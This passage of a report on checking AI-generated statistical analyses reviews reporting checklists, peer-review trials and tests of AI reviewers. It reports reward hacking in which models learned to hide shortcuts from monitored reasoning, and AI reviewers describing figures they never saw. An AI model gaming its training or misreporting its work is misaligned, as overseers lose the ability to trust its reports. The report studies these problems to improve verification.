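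The silent errors in the eye study were mostly in the middle column. A program could have found the wrong boundary if the plan had said "at least 70 letters" instead of leaving the choice open. It could also have found the injection count by comparing the model formula with the list of exclusions. Wu and colleagues recommend giving eligibility rules exact boundaries, avoiding words such as "may" and "consider" in plans, and requiring tests of the model's assumptions. They also want an expert to compare the formula with the plan line by line. A program can do much of that comparison if the plan lists variables under the same names as the data.

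The right-hand column is harder to reduce to rules, because choices such as the control group have no exact threshold between right and wrong. Even a rule that looks mechanical may need judgement. Altman described using an unpaired test on paired data as an apparently definite error, but gave an exception. If researchers compare each sick newborn with the next baby born in the same hospital, the pairs may exist only on paper, and ignoring them may be reasonable. A program that flagged every unpaired test on paired data would raise a false alarm in such cases.

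Conclusions are also hard to check because a good explanation is easy to produce. Altman discussed a large randomised trial of ultrasound scans in pregnancy that found more babies of low birth weight among women who had frequent scans. This was the only significant difference among more than 20 variables and was not a main outcome, but most of the paper's discussion was about it. The researchers argued that the effect was plausible, which Altman called almost worthless as an argument because doctors can explain any finding. Language models can too, so a verifier should give little credit for a plausible explanation and look at how many variables the analyst tested.

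### When the written steps leave something out

An obvious objection to step-level verification is that a verifier can judge only the reasoning an AI writes down, which may not show what the system did. There is good evidence that this happens and that training can make it worse.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a case of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in training by taking a shortcut instead of doing the task. Google analysed a small training run that penalised the model for openly discussing shortcuts in its written reasoning. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent during the run, so anyone who monitored only the text would have thought the problem was disappearing.

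Signs of hacking in the model's solutions increased by 26%, and the share of shortcuts it did not mention rose from 11.2% at the beginning to 36.4% by the end. If the signs in the solutions are a fair measure of the number of shortcuts, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2). In a comparable run where training had no access to the reasoning, the model kept discussing shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that training pressure on the reasoning caused the model to mention them less.

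The percentages come from one small run that contributed to no production model, so they don't describe Gemini 4 Argon or AI analysts in general. The written reasoning remained useful, since the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts at the end. But an explanation that mentioned no shortcuts had become weaker evidence that the model hadn't taken any.

The mismatch can also arise without a penalty for mentioning shortcuts. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes a replication with openly available models that added a common training term to discourage a model from moving too far from its original behaviour. Models trained this way learned to take shortcuts while their written reasoning described actually solving the problem.

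An AI's account of its work can differ from its code even when the AI isn't gaming anything, as the undisclosed rerun in the eye study showed.

The best answer to the objection is to check the code, the data and the logs as well as the prose. In the trial with two eyes per patient, the AI might write that it "accounted for the correlation between eyes". A reviewer can confirm this by finding either a term for the patient in the model or a line that averages the measurements from each patient's two eyes, in which case the test should use 100 averages and not 200 rows. If neither is there, the AI's sentence is false. Similarly, if the AI writes that it tested the model's assumptions, the log should contain the test and its result.

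Code shows which variable the AI left out but not why. An AI that had already seen the results could leave out a confounder and give a plausible reason for doing so. To check choices like that, the reviewer needs the analysis plan written before the data were available and a list of the analyses the AI abandoned.

When organisations train or fine-tune their own AI analysts, it is also safer to penalise them for the number of models in the log than for what they write in their reasoning. An AI that writes "I tried 40 models and chose this one" has admitted to a serious problem, but Google's finding suggests that if this admission lowers its score, the next version might search just as much and leave out the sentence. Not penalising the written reasoning helps keep it informative.

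## Using checklists so that they change something

An organisation can give an AI analyst a list of what to report, and give the reviewer the same list to check. Medical journals have done this for decades with reporting checklists, which set out what a given type of paper should include. In randomised trials, researchers have tested several ways of using these checklists, and most made little difference.

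### What a checklist asks for

The best-known reporting checklist is CONSORT, first published in 1996 for randomised trials. The latest revision, *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), has 30 items. One covers how researchers determined the sample size. Another covers, for each outcome, the number of participants analysed, the result in each group, and the size and precision of the estimated effect. The 2025 revision added an item on how researchers handled missing data. The checklist also covers where readers can find the analysis plan and statistical code.

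A paper can satisfy these items and still be wrong. Sung and colleagues explained their sample size and gave a confidence interval, so someone ticking off items would have passed the octreotide paper on both, even though the sample was small and the interval was wrong. CONSORT also asks for an interpretation consistent with the results. The paper's conclusion of "equally effective" was not, but seeing that takes some understanding of statistics.

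Hopewell and colleagues state that CONSORT is not meant for assessing a trial's quality. *Large Language Model Analysis of Reporting Quality of Randomized Clinical Trial Articles* (2025) describes complete reporting as necessary but not sufficient for rigorous research. Complete reporting is still worth having, since readers could tell that the octreotide trial was too small only because its report included the numbers.

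### How little ordinary review adds

The BioMed Central medical journals publish every submitted version of a paper and its reviews. *Impact of peer review on reports of randomised trials* (Hopewell, Collins and colleagues, 2014) used these records to compare the first and last versions of 93 trial reports from 2012.

At first, 46 reports apparently did not describe how the researchers had generated the random sequence that decided who got which treatment. Eleven of them (about a quarter) added this information during review, and the other 35 did not. For allocation concealment, nine of 59 reports (about 15%) added the missing description, and the other 50 did not.

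Reviewers did better with conclusions, and 27 reports had theirs toned down after a reviewer's comment. But reviewers also made some papers worse. In 15 cases the authors added an analysis at a reviewer's request and didn't say that it was unplanned. Two papers gained a sample size calculation made after the fact. The study covered only published papers, so it can't show how many badly reported trials the journals turned away.

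### Asking authors to complete the list

The easiest approach is to make authors fill in the checklist. *Impact of a short version of the CONSORT checklist for peer reviewers* (Speich, Schroter and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2014 survey in which 106 of 168 journals mentioned CONSORT in their instructions, and 38 of those required a completed checklist.

*A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and Sena, 2019) tested a checklist requirement at the journal *PLOS ONE*, using ARRIVE, a checklist for animal studies. The trial randomised 1,689 manuscripts into two groups. Authors in one group had to complete the checklist and give the page where they addressed each item, but nobody compared their answers with the manuscript. Authors in the other group were not asked to complete it.

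The journal accepted 672 of the manuscripts, and trained assessors scored them on 38 points. No paper met all of them. The typical paper met 14 points without the request and 15 with it. Only one point improved significantly. The share of papers that described the animals' living conditions, such as food and lighting, rose from 52% to 74%.

That point may have improved because authors can usually supply such details without admitting to a weakness. The share of papers reporting whether the people measuring the outcomes knew which animals had received the treatment stayed at 19%. The request may have had other benefits, since 42% of papers with it stated whether the researchers had assigned animals at random, against 29% of papers without it, but Hair and colleagues had not planned that comparison.

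Completed checklists can also be wrong. *Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors adequately reflecting what information is actually reported* (Blanco, Biggane and Cobo, 2018) compared the checklists of 12 published trials with the papers. Six trials needed a special version of CONSORT, for instance because they had randomised whole groups of people, but none used it. In five of the other six, the checklist did not fully match the paper on six core items. The true error rate is uncertain with only 12 trials, but these errors occurred even though the journals required the checklist and published it.

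In one of those papers, the researchers claimed to have described allocation concealment. In the relevant passage, they wrote that someone had picked a card "blindly" for each participant, which doesn't explain how they kept the next assignment hidden. They may have believed that they had answered the question.

Some evidence favours author checklists. Hair and colleagues cite research in which reporting improved at ten *Nature* journals, compared with similar journals, after the *Nature* journals required a checklist at the first revision. Authors have a strong reason to cooperate at that stage because the journal is seriously considering their paper. But the journals were not randomised, and other policies may have contributed to the improvement.

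Helping authors write has had mixed results. According to *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting* (Blanco, Schroter and colleagues, 2020), one online writing tool based on CONSORT moderately improved completeness, while another, which authors used when revising their papers, had no benefit. A more recent trial by Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2025) found no reliable evidence that giving authors customized article templates improves reporting.

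### Reminding reviewers

Speich, Mann and colleagues (2023) tried the same idea on reviewers in *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*. They randomised 510 clinical trial reports at seven journals. For half of the reports, reviewers received an extra email that listed and briefly explained ten important, often neglected CONSORT items. The email asked them to check the items and request whatever was missing.

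Among the 243 published reports, those whose reviewers had received the email adequately covered 69.3% of the ten items, compared with 66.6% for the others. The difference of 2.7 percentage points had a confidence interval from −2.6 to 8.0. This rules out a gain as large as the 14-point rise, from 56% to 70%, that the researchers had considered when planning the trial.

A parallel trial used a similar checklist for trial protocols. The 178 published protocols covered 46.1% of the items with the email and 45.6% without it. This result is useful because the protocols had plenty of room to improve.

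The Cochrane review also concludes that reminders probably have little or no effect, based on two trials with 421 manuscripts. These are evidently the same two trials, since their 243 and 178 manuscripts add up to 421, so the review is not independent confirmation.

Speich and colleagues suggest that reviewers already had too much to do, or knew the checklist no better than the authors did. Reviewers may also have asked for missing items and been ignored. The email probably arrived in time, because there was only one case where all the reviewers had finished before it could go out.

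### Having someone ask for what is missing

An earlier trial at *Medicina Clínica* had found little benefit from merely suggesting a checklist to reviewers. The same team then tried a more demanding version at the journal. In *Effect of using reporting guidelines during peer review* (2011), Cobo, Cortés and colleagues randomised 92 manuscripts that had passed ordinary review. For 51 of them, the authors also received a review by a senior statistician who had gone through the relevant checklist, usually STROBE, the equivalent of CONSORT for observational studies.

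The statistician made an average of 13.5 suggestions per paper and took about 70 minutes to read each paper and write the suggestions. Some only asked for missing facts, such as the dates of data collection. Others asked authors to check whether their results held up if they used a different cutoff to divide patients into groups.

Raters who did not know which papers had received the extra review scored overall quality from 1 to 5. The extra review raised the score by 0.25 points, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.54. The interval includes no effect, and the estimated increase was smaller than the 0.40 the researchers had hoped for. On a simpler measure, 43% of papers with the extra review improved, compared with 20% of the others. The trial therefore gives moderate evidence of a small benefit. The statistician was again an extra reviewer, so the checklist may not account for all of the improvement.

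Authors followed the statistician's suggestions less closely than the ordinary reviewers'. Cobo and colleagues think some requests came too late. An author who never planned a sample size can't truthfully give a reason for it after the study ends.

Bruce and colleagues combined this trial with the earlier one and concluded that checklists did not improve manuscripts. But the first trial tested a suggestion to reviewers and the second tested an additional review by an expert, so the combined result is a poor guide to the effect of either.

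The clearest improvement came from the trial by Blanco and colleagues at *BMJ Open*. Authors had already completed a checklist for all 24 manuscripts. For half of them, a PhD student who knew CONSORT well used the checklist to find the passages that supposedly covered eight core items. If something was missing, the student wrote a specific request with an example of good reporting. In one request, the student asked authors to say exactly who did not know which treatment patients were receiving, instead of just calling the trial "double-blind". The editor sent these requests to the authors with the ordinary reviews.

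After revision, the papers with this check adequately reported an average of 7.01 of the eight items, and the others 5.68. The difference, adjusted for starting scores, was 1.43 items (interval 0.31 to 2.58). Of the nine checked papers that authors revised, six reached the full score and two more improved. Three of the nine unchecked papers improved.

The trial was small, and the averages include invented scores for six papers that the journal rejected. The worst papers were given the highest scores, on the grounds that rejecting a bad paper is a success. The difference is 1.75 items without those six papers, so this scoring rule did not create the effect. The effect disappears only if we assume that all three rejected papers in the unchecked group would have become perfect and that none of those in the checked group would have improved, which is very unlikely. A larger limitation is that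 the outcome covered only the eight items the student had asked about, so the trial shows that authors respond to specific requests but not that the rest of the paper gets better.

### Why some versions worked

| How people used the checklist | Papers analysed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Authors completed it and nobody checked the answers (Hair and colleagues) | 672 | One of 38 points improved |
| Reviewers received a reminder (Speich and colleagues) | 243 reports and 178 protocols | No clear change in either |
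| A statistician wrote an extra review based on it (Cobo and colleagues) | 92 | Quality up by 0.25 on a five-point scale, possibly by chance |
| A trained person checked the authors' answers and asked for missing items (Blanco and colleagues) | 24 | 1.43 more of eight items reported |

The last trial is fairly comparable with the reminder trial, because both counted how many items from a short list the papers reported, and the lists shared several items. Its gain of 1.43 items out of eight is about 18 percentage points (interval 4 to 32), compared with 2.7 for the reminders. The two intervals overlap slightly, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

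Three differences probably explain most of it. First, one named person was assigned to apply the list, while the reminders gave busy reviewers an extra task. Second, that person checked every item against the text and recorded a verdict, whereas a reviewer could read the reminder and write nothing about it. Third, someone checked the authors' answers. Authors in the *PLOS ONE* trial had also given page numbers, but nobody checked them. No trial has varied these features one at a time, so it isn't clear which matters most.

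The list also has to be short and precise. Hair and colleagues had to turn the ARRIVE checklist into 108 questions before they could score papers with it. One question was whether a paper stated the unit of analysis for at least one test, and trained assessors agreed on the answer no better than chance. A later version, *The ARRIVE guidelines 2.0*, puts ten essential items first and has authors state whether the unit is a single animal, a litter or a cage, which is much easier to answer and to check.

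### Checklists for an AI analyst

An AI analyst can fill in any checklist with fluent sentences, so its completed form is even weaker evidence than a human author's. *Feasibility and impact of a large language model pipeline* (2026) cites a study in which GPT models wrote abstracts from full trial reports. Readers found the GPT abstracts easier to read than the originals, but the GPT versions met substantially fewer CONSORT items.

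Each checklist item should require a pointer to a line of code, a table or a log entry. The table in this section adapts four items from CONSORT 2025.

| Question for the AI analyst | Answer to reject | Evidence to require |
|---|---|---|
| Which patients did the analysis exclude, and why? | "Exclusions followed the plan." | The line with each rule, and the row counts before and after it |
| How did it handle missing data? | "Missing values were handled appropriately." | The line that drops or fills them, and the number affected in each group |
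| How large and how precise was the effect? | "The effect was robust." | The output file with the estimate and interval, and the script that wrote it |
| Which analyses were not in the plan? | "Additional analyses were exploratory." | The log of every model, next to the stored plan |

A program can open every pointer, which nobody did for the page numbers in the *PLOS ONE* trial. It can confirm that the line exists and that the row counts match the log. But a pointer can lead to a real passage that doesn't answer the question, as in the paper about picking cards. A person who can read the code still has to decide whether the line does what the AI said it does, at least for the items that could change the conclusion.

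The form should also accept "not done" as an answer. If the AI treats every blank as something to fix, it may calculate a sample size after the fact or run another analysis, as some authors did to please their reviewers.

Following these pointers by hand takes time. The student at *BMJ Open* averaged 87 minutes per paper for eight items, so there is an obvious case for having another AI do the first pass.

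### How accurate are AI checkers?

Researchers have begun testing language models as checkers. *Using Large Language Models to Assess the Consistency of Randomized Controlled Trials* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested them on trials of AI-based treatments, using a version of CONSORT written for such trials. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* (Tsybulnik, Gillette and Heston, 2026) had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each judge 20 published immunology trials on 37 CONSORT points. These three models are no longer among the strongest.

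That study mainly compared the models' average scores, which are a poor measure of accuracy. Two models could each judge that a paper omits seven of the 37 points, and so give it the same score, without agreeing on any of the seven. Tsybulnik and colleagues also looked at agreement between the models, which is more informative, but models can agree because they make the same mistakes.

An organisation needs to know how often the checker is right about each item. A model that gave the correct verdict on 90% of items would still make nearly four mistakes per paper on a 37-item checklist, and about one on an eight-item checklist.

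To measure the AI's accuracy, an expert can judge a sample of the organisation's own reports item by item without seeing the AI's verdicts, and someone can then compare the two sets of verdicts. Ideally, a second expert judges some of the same reports, because if the experts disagree about an item, its wording probably needs fixing before anyone can say how accurate the AI is.

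## Using AI systems as reviewers

An AI reviewer has to find the errors in a paper or an analysis without a checklist of what to look for. Researchers test such systems by deliberately inserting errors and counting how many the system finds, as Schroter and colleagues did with human reviewers. Some systems find almost none of the errors and others find most of them, but the tests differ enough in design to explain much of that range.

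### A test with 357 seeded errors

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues ran the most detailed of these tests in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026). They used 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine learning papers, all posted online after the tested models' training cutoffs. None of the papers is medical, so the results are only a rough guide to how well these systems would review a clinical analysis.

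Each paper came in four copies. One copy stayed clean, and an AI put four errors into each of the others, one of each type:

- A citation error misstates what a cited paper found, for example by changing 14.3% to 16.5%.
- A numerical error makes the paper's numbers disagree, such as an abstract that mentions 140 galaxies when the study analysed 14.
- A mathematical error changes a formula, for instance by replacing a sum with a product.
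- General errors range from a typo to an abstract that contradicts the rest of the paper.

Every type had subtle, clear and blatant versions. One paper had too few equations for mathematical errors, which left 357 errors in total.

Zubeldia and colleagues compared twelve reviewer systems. Six were single calls to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, with either a one-sentence request for a referee report or almost 6,000 words of instructions on what to check and how. Two used Claude Code, a programming agent that can run scripts and download papers, with the same two prompts. Three were reviewers that anyone can use. The last was the researchers' own system, Skepthical, which has separate modules for the four types of error and combines models from three companies.

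The table shows the percentage of errors that nine of the systems found, first in astrophysics and then in machine learning.

| System and instructions | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, one sentence | 22 / 29 | 80 / 80 | 74 / 78 | 67 / 69 | 60 / 64 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one sentence | 9 / 13 | 56 / 56 | 33 / 40 | 49 / 67 | 37 / 44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one sentence | 4 / 0 | 13 / 4 | 2 / 11 | 27 / 29 | 12 / 11 |
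| GPT-5.5, detailed | 18 / 58 | 80 / 91 | 76 / 91 | 73 / 84 | 61 / 81 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, detailed | 21 / 58 | 79 / 84 | 55 / 78 | 58 / 69 | 53 / 72 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, detailed | 11 / 27 | 58 / 58 | 45 / 62 | 36 / 58 | 37 / 51 |
| Claude Code, one sentence | 9 / 16 | 42 / 42 | 19 / 24 | 44 / 56 | 29 / 34 |
| Claude Code, detailed | 27 / 60 | 91 / 87 | 71 / 71 | 56 / 76 | 61 / 73 |
| Skepthical | 47 / 53 | 80 / 91 | 74 / 78 | 82 / 84 | 71 / 77 |

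The choice of model made the largest difference. With the same one-sentence request, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were 49 percentage points apart in astrophysics and 53 in machine learning. All three companies have since released newer models, so the ranking is out of date. But a gap that large is a good reason to test a model before relying on its reviews.

Detailed instructions helped the weaker models most. Gemini gained 25 points in astrophysics and 40 in machine learning, and Claude gained 17 and 28. GPT-5.5 gained 17 points in machine learning and almost nothing in astrophysics.

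Of the three public systems, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer found 41% of the errors in astrophysics, the only field where it was tested. The other two, which are small open models, found less than 3% in both fields.

The systems usually found more obvious errors more often, but general errors did not follow this pattern. In machine learning, the systems found 71% of the subtle general errors, 45% of the clear ones and 81% of the blatant ones. The subtle ones were mostly typos and other presentation mistakes, while the clear ones included results that did not match the methods and references to evidence missing from the paper. A mismatch between methods and results matters far more in an analysis than a typo, so the "General" column overstates how useful the systems are.

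A panel of three AI models decided whether each review had found each error. For one paper, a researcher repeated these decisions without seeing the panel's and agreed on 127 of 132. In all five disagreements, the panel had counted a detection that the researcher rejected, so the percentages may be a few points too high.

### What running code and opening sources added

With detailed instructions, a single call to the model detected 79% of numerical errors in astrophysics and 55% of mathematical errors. Claude Code, which gave the same model tools, detected 91% and 71%. The tools made no clear difference in machine learning, where the papers contained fewer equations.

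However, Claude Code did not always use the tools it had. Given the one-sentence request, it read each astrophysics paper and replied without writing any scripts, and it found fewer errors than the single call did. Given detailed instructions, it wrote 21 scripts across those papers but never downloaded a cited paper, although it could have.

Skepthical has to open a cited paper before judging a claim about it. In astrophysics, it found 47% of the citation errors, and no other system found more than 27%. It had no such lead in machine learning, probably because the models had already learned that literature in training. More of the citation errors in machine learning were also recognisable without opening the source, such as a famous method credited to the wrong paper.

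The astrophysics result is the better guide for reviewing an AI-generated analysis, because an organisation's own data, plan and logs are not in any model's training data. The system should therefore force the AI reviewer to open those files, and should record that it did.

A compulsory check still misses whatever the AI doesn't select for checking. Skepthical's numerical module caught 27 of the 36 numerical errors found in its astrophysics reviews, and its citation module caught 11 of the 21 citation errors. A general reading of the paper caught the rest. When these modules missed an error, it was usually because they had never selected the statement containing it. An organisation can avoid some of these misses by listing in advance what the reviewer must check, such as every exclusion rule and every variable in the model.

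Skepthical's overall lead in astrophysics was also small when Zubeldia and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a shorter prompt of 471 words, which named the four types of error with a brief example of each. With this prompt, GPT-5.5 found 69% of the errors, compared with 71% for Skepthical.

### False alarms

With the short prompt, 17% to 27% of the single models' objections to the clean copies in astrophysics were clearly wrong, compared with 3% to 6% with the detailed instructions. So naming the types of error was enough to produce much of the gain in detection, and the remaining 5,500 words mainly prevented false alarms. The detailed instructions had no such advantage in machine learning.

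For most of the systems in the table, less than 10% of objections were false alarms. Skepthical raised 205 objections to the 30 clean papers, and about seven were clearly wrong. The number of false alarms per paper is more useful for planning a reviewer's workload, because the percentage can rise even when there are fewer false alarms. In machine learning, GPT-5.5 raised 12 false alarms with the one-sentence request and 9 with the detailed instructions, but its false-alarm rate rose from 9% to 13% because its total objections fell from 131 to 69.

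The AI reviewers' objections to mathematics were the least reliable. Among the stronger systems, 30% of mathematical objections were wrong in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of general objections. An AI analyst that automatically changed every formula its reviewer flagged would therefore introduce errors into many correct ones.

The false-alarm figures are less trustworthy than the detection rates. The AI judges often disagreed about whether an objection was valid, and no person checked their verdicts. The judging also relied on Skepthical's own mathematics module to check mathematical objections, which may have favoured Skepthical.

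*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used an AI checker to look for errors in published AI research. In this checker, GPT-5 lists objective errors and a second call to the same model removes doubtful ones. The researchers reviewed its 316 objections to 60 papers and confirmed 263 of them (83%). They considered only 86 of the confirmed objections, about a quarter of the original 316, serious enough to affect a paper's results or confuse its readers.

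In a separate test, the checker found 60% of 90 seeded errors. A system whose objections are usually right can still miss a large share of the errors, so a short list of valid objections doesn't prove that the rest of an analysis is sound.

### Why detection rates differ so much

An AI system asked for a general review may miss errors that it would find if told to check for them. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) seeded 145 errors into 55 submissions to a machine-learning conference and made sure that each paper contained the evidence needed to spot its errors. Two open models, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral-Large, found 12.1% of the errors when they wrote an ordinary review and 22.2% when told to check claims against tables and figures. Both models are now old, so the near-doubling is more informative than the rates themselves.

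A reviewer can also notice an error and leave it out of the review. *ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) describes a small model that logs claims and open questions as it reads, then writes a review from the log. In 115 papers with one logical error each, the model found 27% of the errors, while the best competing system found 21%. Some of the errors it missed were in its log but not in its review. Whoever sets up an AI reviewer should therefore ask for a complete list of suspected errors and keep the log.

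Training on human reviews may make this problem worse. Fang and colleagues also tested two models the same size as ProReviewer that had learned mainly by imitating example reviews. These models found only 2% and 5% of the errors. Human reviewers don't list most of the errors in a paper either, so a model can learn to write a convincing review without learning to find errors.

Some errors are also much easier to catch than others. Pixtral-Large found about 70% of a group of errors that included claims like "significantly outperforms the baseline (p = 0.08)", where the contradiction is in one sentence. In its ordinary reviews, neither model found any reversed trends, such as text saying that accuracy fell when the table showed it rising. The models found fewer errors when they were given the figures. Half of the reviews written without figures described figures the model had never received,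 so an AI's statement that it inspected a plot is poor evidence that it did.

The researchers' choice of errors can also lower the detection rate. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had GPT 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro insert errors that undermined a paper's main claims. If a model could find an error it had inserted, the researchers removed that error. This step alone removed 726 of GPT 5's 1,358 errors (53%). GPT 5 also performed best on the final test of 713 errors, finding 39% when it could name up to ten suspicious passages and 9% when only its first choice counted. The test was designed to be difficult, so 39% is not an estimate of the share of ordinary errors GPT 5 would find.

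The only one of these tests to use medical papers had the highest rates. *Diagnostic efficacy of Kimi and DeepSeek in detecting statistical results errors* (Zheng, Jiang and Wang, 2025) tested ten combinations of model and prompt on 21 biomedical papers with errors in their statistical results and 21 without. DeepSeek's reasoning mode, with statistical terms in the prompt and one table at a time, flagged all 21 faulty papers, but also six of the 21 sound ones.

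With so few papers, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, about 85% to 100% for the share of faulty papers the method flagged and 50% to 86% for the share of sound papers it passed. Half of the papers in the test had errors, which makes the method look better. If only one in ten did, a batch of 100 would produce 10 correct warnings and about 26 false ones. With another prompt, which included two articles from the literature as a reference, the model classified 38 of the 42 papers correctly, the best overall result. Zheng and colleagues recommend using that prompt to screen papers and the table-by-table one to examine those it flags.

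The rates in this table describe different tasks, so they cannot rank the systems.

| Test | Errors | What the AI had to do | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 115 logical errors | Write a review | 2% to 27% |
| Alharbi | 145 contradictions and unsupported claims | Write a review, without or with an instruction to cross-check | 12% or 22% |
| Xi and colleagues | 713 errors that undermine a main claim, with easy ones removed | List up to ten suspicious passages | 20% to 39% |
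| Zubeldia and colleagues, single models | 357 errors, from typos to wrong formulas | Write a referee report from one sentence of instructions | 11% to 64% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, single models | The same 357 errors | Follow detailed instructions | 37% to 81% |
| Bianchi and colleagues | 90 objective errors | Find errors | 60% |
| Zheng and colleagues, DeepSeek's reasoning mode | Statistical errors in 21 papers | Find statistical errors | 48% to 100% of the papers |

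All these systems reviewed papers without the data and code behind them, so the rates are weak evidence of how often an AI reviewer would catch a silent coding fault like those in the eye study.

### Comparison with human reviewers

Human generalists found about 30% of the major errors in medical papers. The best AI reviewers have found more than twice that share in other tests, but no study appears to have given both the same seeded errors, so the two rates can't be compared directly.

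The medical tests mostly used faults in design and interpretation, such as biased randomisation. Zubeldia and colleagues left out missing controls, inadequate experiments and questions of interpretation because such problems often have no clear right answer. An AI reviewer with code would have a good chance of noticing the wrong confidence interval in the octreotide paper, but these tests give much less reason to expect it to object to the paper's conclusion.

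*Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal* (2026) measured how closely four AI models agreed with experts on a questionnaire about 24 papers on a virus that may cause breast cancer. GPT-5 and its smaller version agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. The Gemini models were more lenient than the experts about whether a paper met the criteria for showing that a microbe causes cancer. The models' most persistent weaknesses were judging methods and finding contradictions within a paper, both of which a statistical reviewer has to do. The study could not directly compare error rates on these tasks.

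There is better evidence that AI reviewers can add something to human review. The 263 errors that people confirmed for Bianchi and colleagues were in papers that had already passed peer review. The reviewers may have noticed some of them and thought them too small to mention, but the errors were still published. Nobody seems to have measured how many errors human reviewers find in papers that an AI has passed.

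### When a second reviewer helps

As with human reviewers, a second AI reviewer adds less when both tend to miss the same errors. Two independent reviewers who each find 30% of the errors find 51% between them (1 − 0.7²), while two who find the same errors find only 30%.

Most pairs fall somewhere between. If the reviewers' detection rates are p₁ and p₂, and r is the correlation between their detections (0 for independent reviewers and 1 for reviewers who find exactly the same errors), the share that at least one of them finds is

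p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂ − r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

For two reviewers at 30%, this simplifies to 0.51 − 0.21r. A correlation of 0.5 would give about 40%, so adding the second reviewer would achieve roughly half of the possible gain.

Zubeldia and colleagues measured these correlations for six reviewers or groups of reviewers on the astrophysics papers and found values between 0.2 and 0.54. The correlation between Skepthical and Claude Code with detailed instructions was 0.27. Skepthical found 71% of the errors and Claude Code found 61%, so the formula gives about 83% for the two together. For numerical errors alone, the correlation was close to zero and the combined rate would be about 98%.

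Similar instructions seem to make reviewers more alike. The correlation was 0.48 between Claude Code and a group of three single models that all used the same detailed prompt. A second AI reviewer should therefore differ from the first in its instructions as well as its model. None of these studies reports how much a second run of the same model would add, but the repeated mistakes in the eye study suggest it would add less than a different system. The overlap between AI and human reviewers on seeded errors also has not been measured.

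A second reviewer's contribution also depends on how many errors the first one finds. An independent second reviewer who finds 30% of the errors raises the share found by 21 percentage points if the first reviewer also finds 30%, but by only six if the first finds 80%. Because a good AI reviewer already finds most contradictory numbers, a human expert's time is better spent reviewing design and interpretation than looking for those errors again.

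It is better to check every objection from both reviewers and use agreement only to decide which to check first. Accepting only the objections that both raise would limit false alarms, but if the reviewers are independent and each finds 30% of the errors, it would catch only 9%.

### Judging the quality of research

AI reviewers do worse at judging the quality of research. Alharbi compared the models' scores with those of human reviewers, who gave clearly rejected papers an average of 3.4 out of 10, borderline papers 5.4 and clearly accepted papers 6.8. Working from the text alone, the two models gave all three groups average scores between 7.0 and 7.2. One of the models then acted as editor and decided whether to accept each paper, and its decisions matched the conference's 60.6% of the time. Accepting every paper with an average AI score of at least 6 did equally well. An organisation that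 used such scores to decide which analyses to release would release nearly all of them.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a related skill, choosing the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test used 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points.

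The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preference in 60% of the pairs, with a margin of error of about ten points. Guessing would give 50%. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree 77% of the time. For the 50 pairs where a further researcher had scored both proposals, the agreement was 83%.

These were relatively clear cases. Before the discussions, and including judgements they were less confident about, the researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time. People are therefore not a reliable standard for every judgement of quality either. An organisation that wants consistent decisions about which analyses are worth doing might copy the discussion step.

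Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. It therefore chose correctly on about four of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question, which is worse than guessing. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered its question. If so, an AI reviewer might also rate an analysis that follows the request closely above one that points out a problem with the request.

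A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that the researchers seemed to have spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that the model had little room to reason and no web search. More time or better tools might raise both the researchers' and the model's scores. But general ability does not seem to be enough, since Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

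## Making sure that findings lead to corrections

An error can survive review even after a reviewer has found it. ProReviewer left some errors out of its reviews even though it had recorded them in its log. In four of the seven published papers that Gardner and Bond still judged unacceptable, nobody had dealt adequately with the statistician's criticisms. Review removes only the errors that are both found and corrected, so a reviewer who finds 60% of the errors and gets half of those corrected removes 30%.

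### Flagged errors that reached print

Schriger, Cooper and colleagues (2002) followed reviewers' comments through to publication at *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, the journal whose two methodology reviewers Day and colleagues also studied. The two reviewers drew up a form with 85 items, 77 of which described substandard features. Two raters used it to score all 32 original research articles in four consecutive issues. The researchers then read the methodology reviews and the authors' correspondence with editors to see whether the reviewer had raised each item and whether the authors had followed the advice.

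Their conference abstract, on the Peer Review Congress web page *Organizers and Advisory Board*, reports 196 substandard features in the published articles, about six per article, but no fatal flaws. The methodology reviewer had already commented on 86 of them (44%), but not on the other 110. Only half of the comments that identified a need for improvement led to an improvement.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much follow-up matters. If half of the comments led to corrections, about 86 further faults were fixed before publication, so the manuscripts started with about 282. The reviewers would then have found 61% of the faults, and the journal would have removed 30%. Perfect follow-up would have raised the share removed to 61%, while reviewers who found every fault would have raised it only to 50% with the same follow-up.

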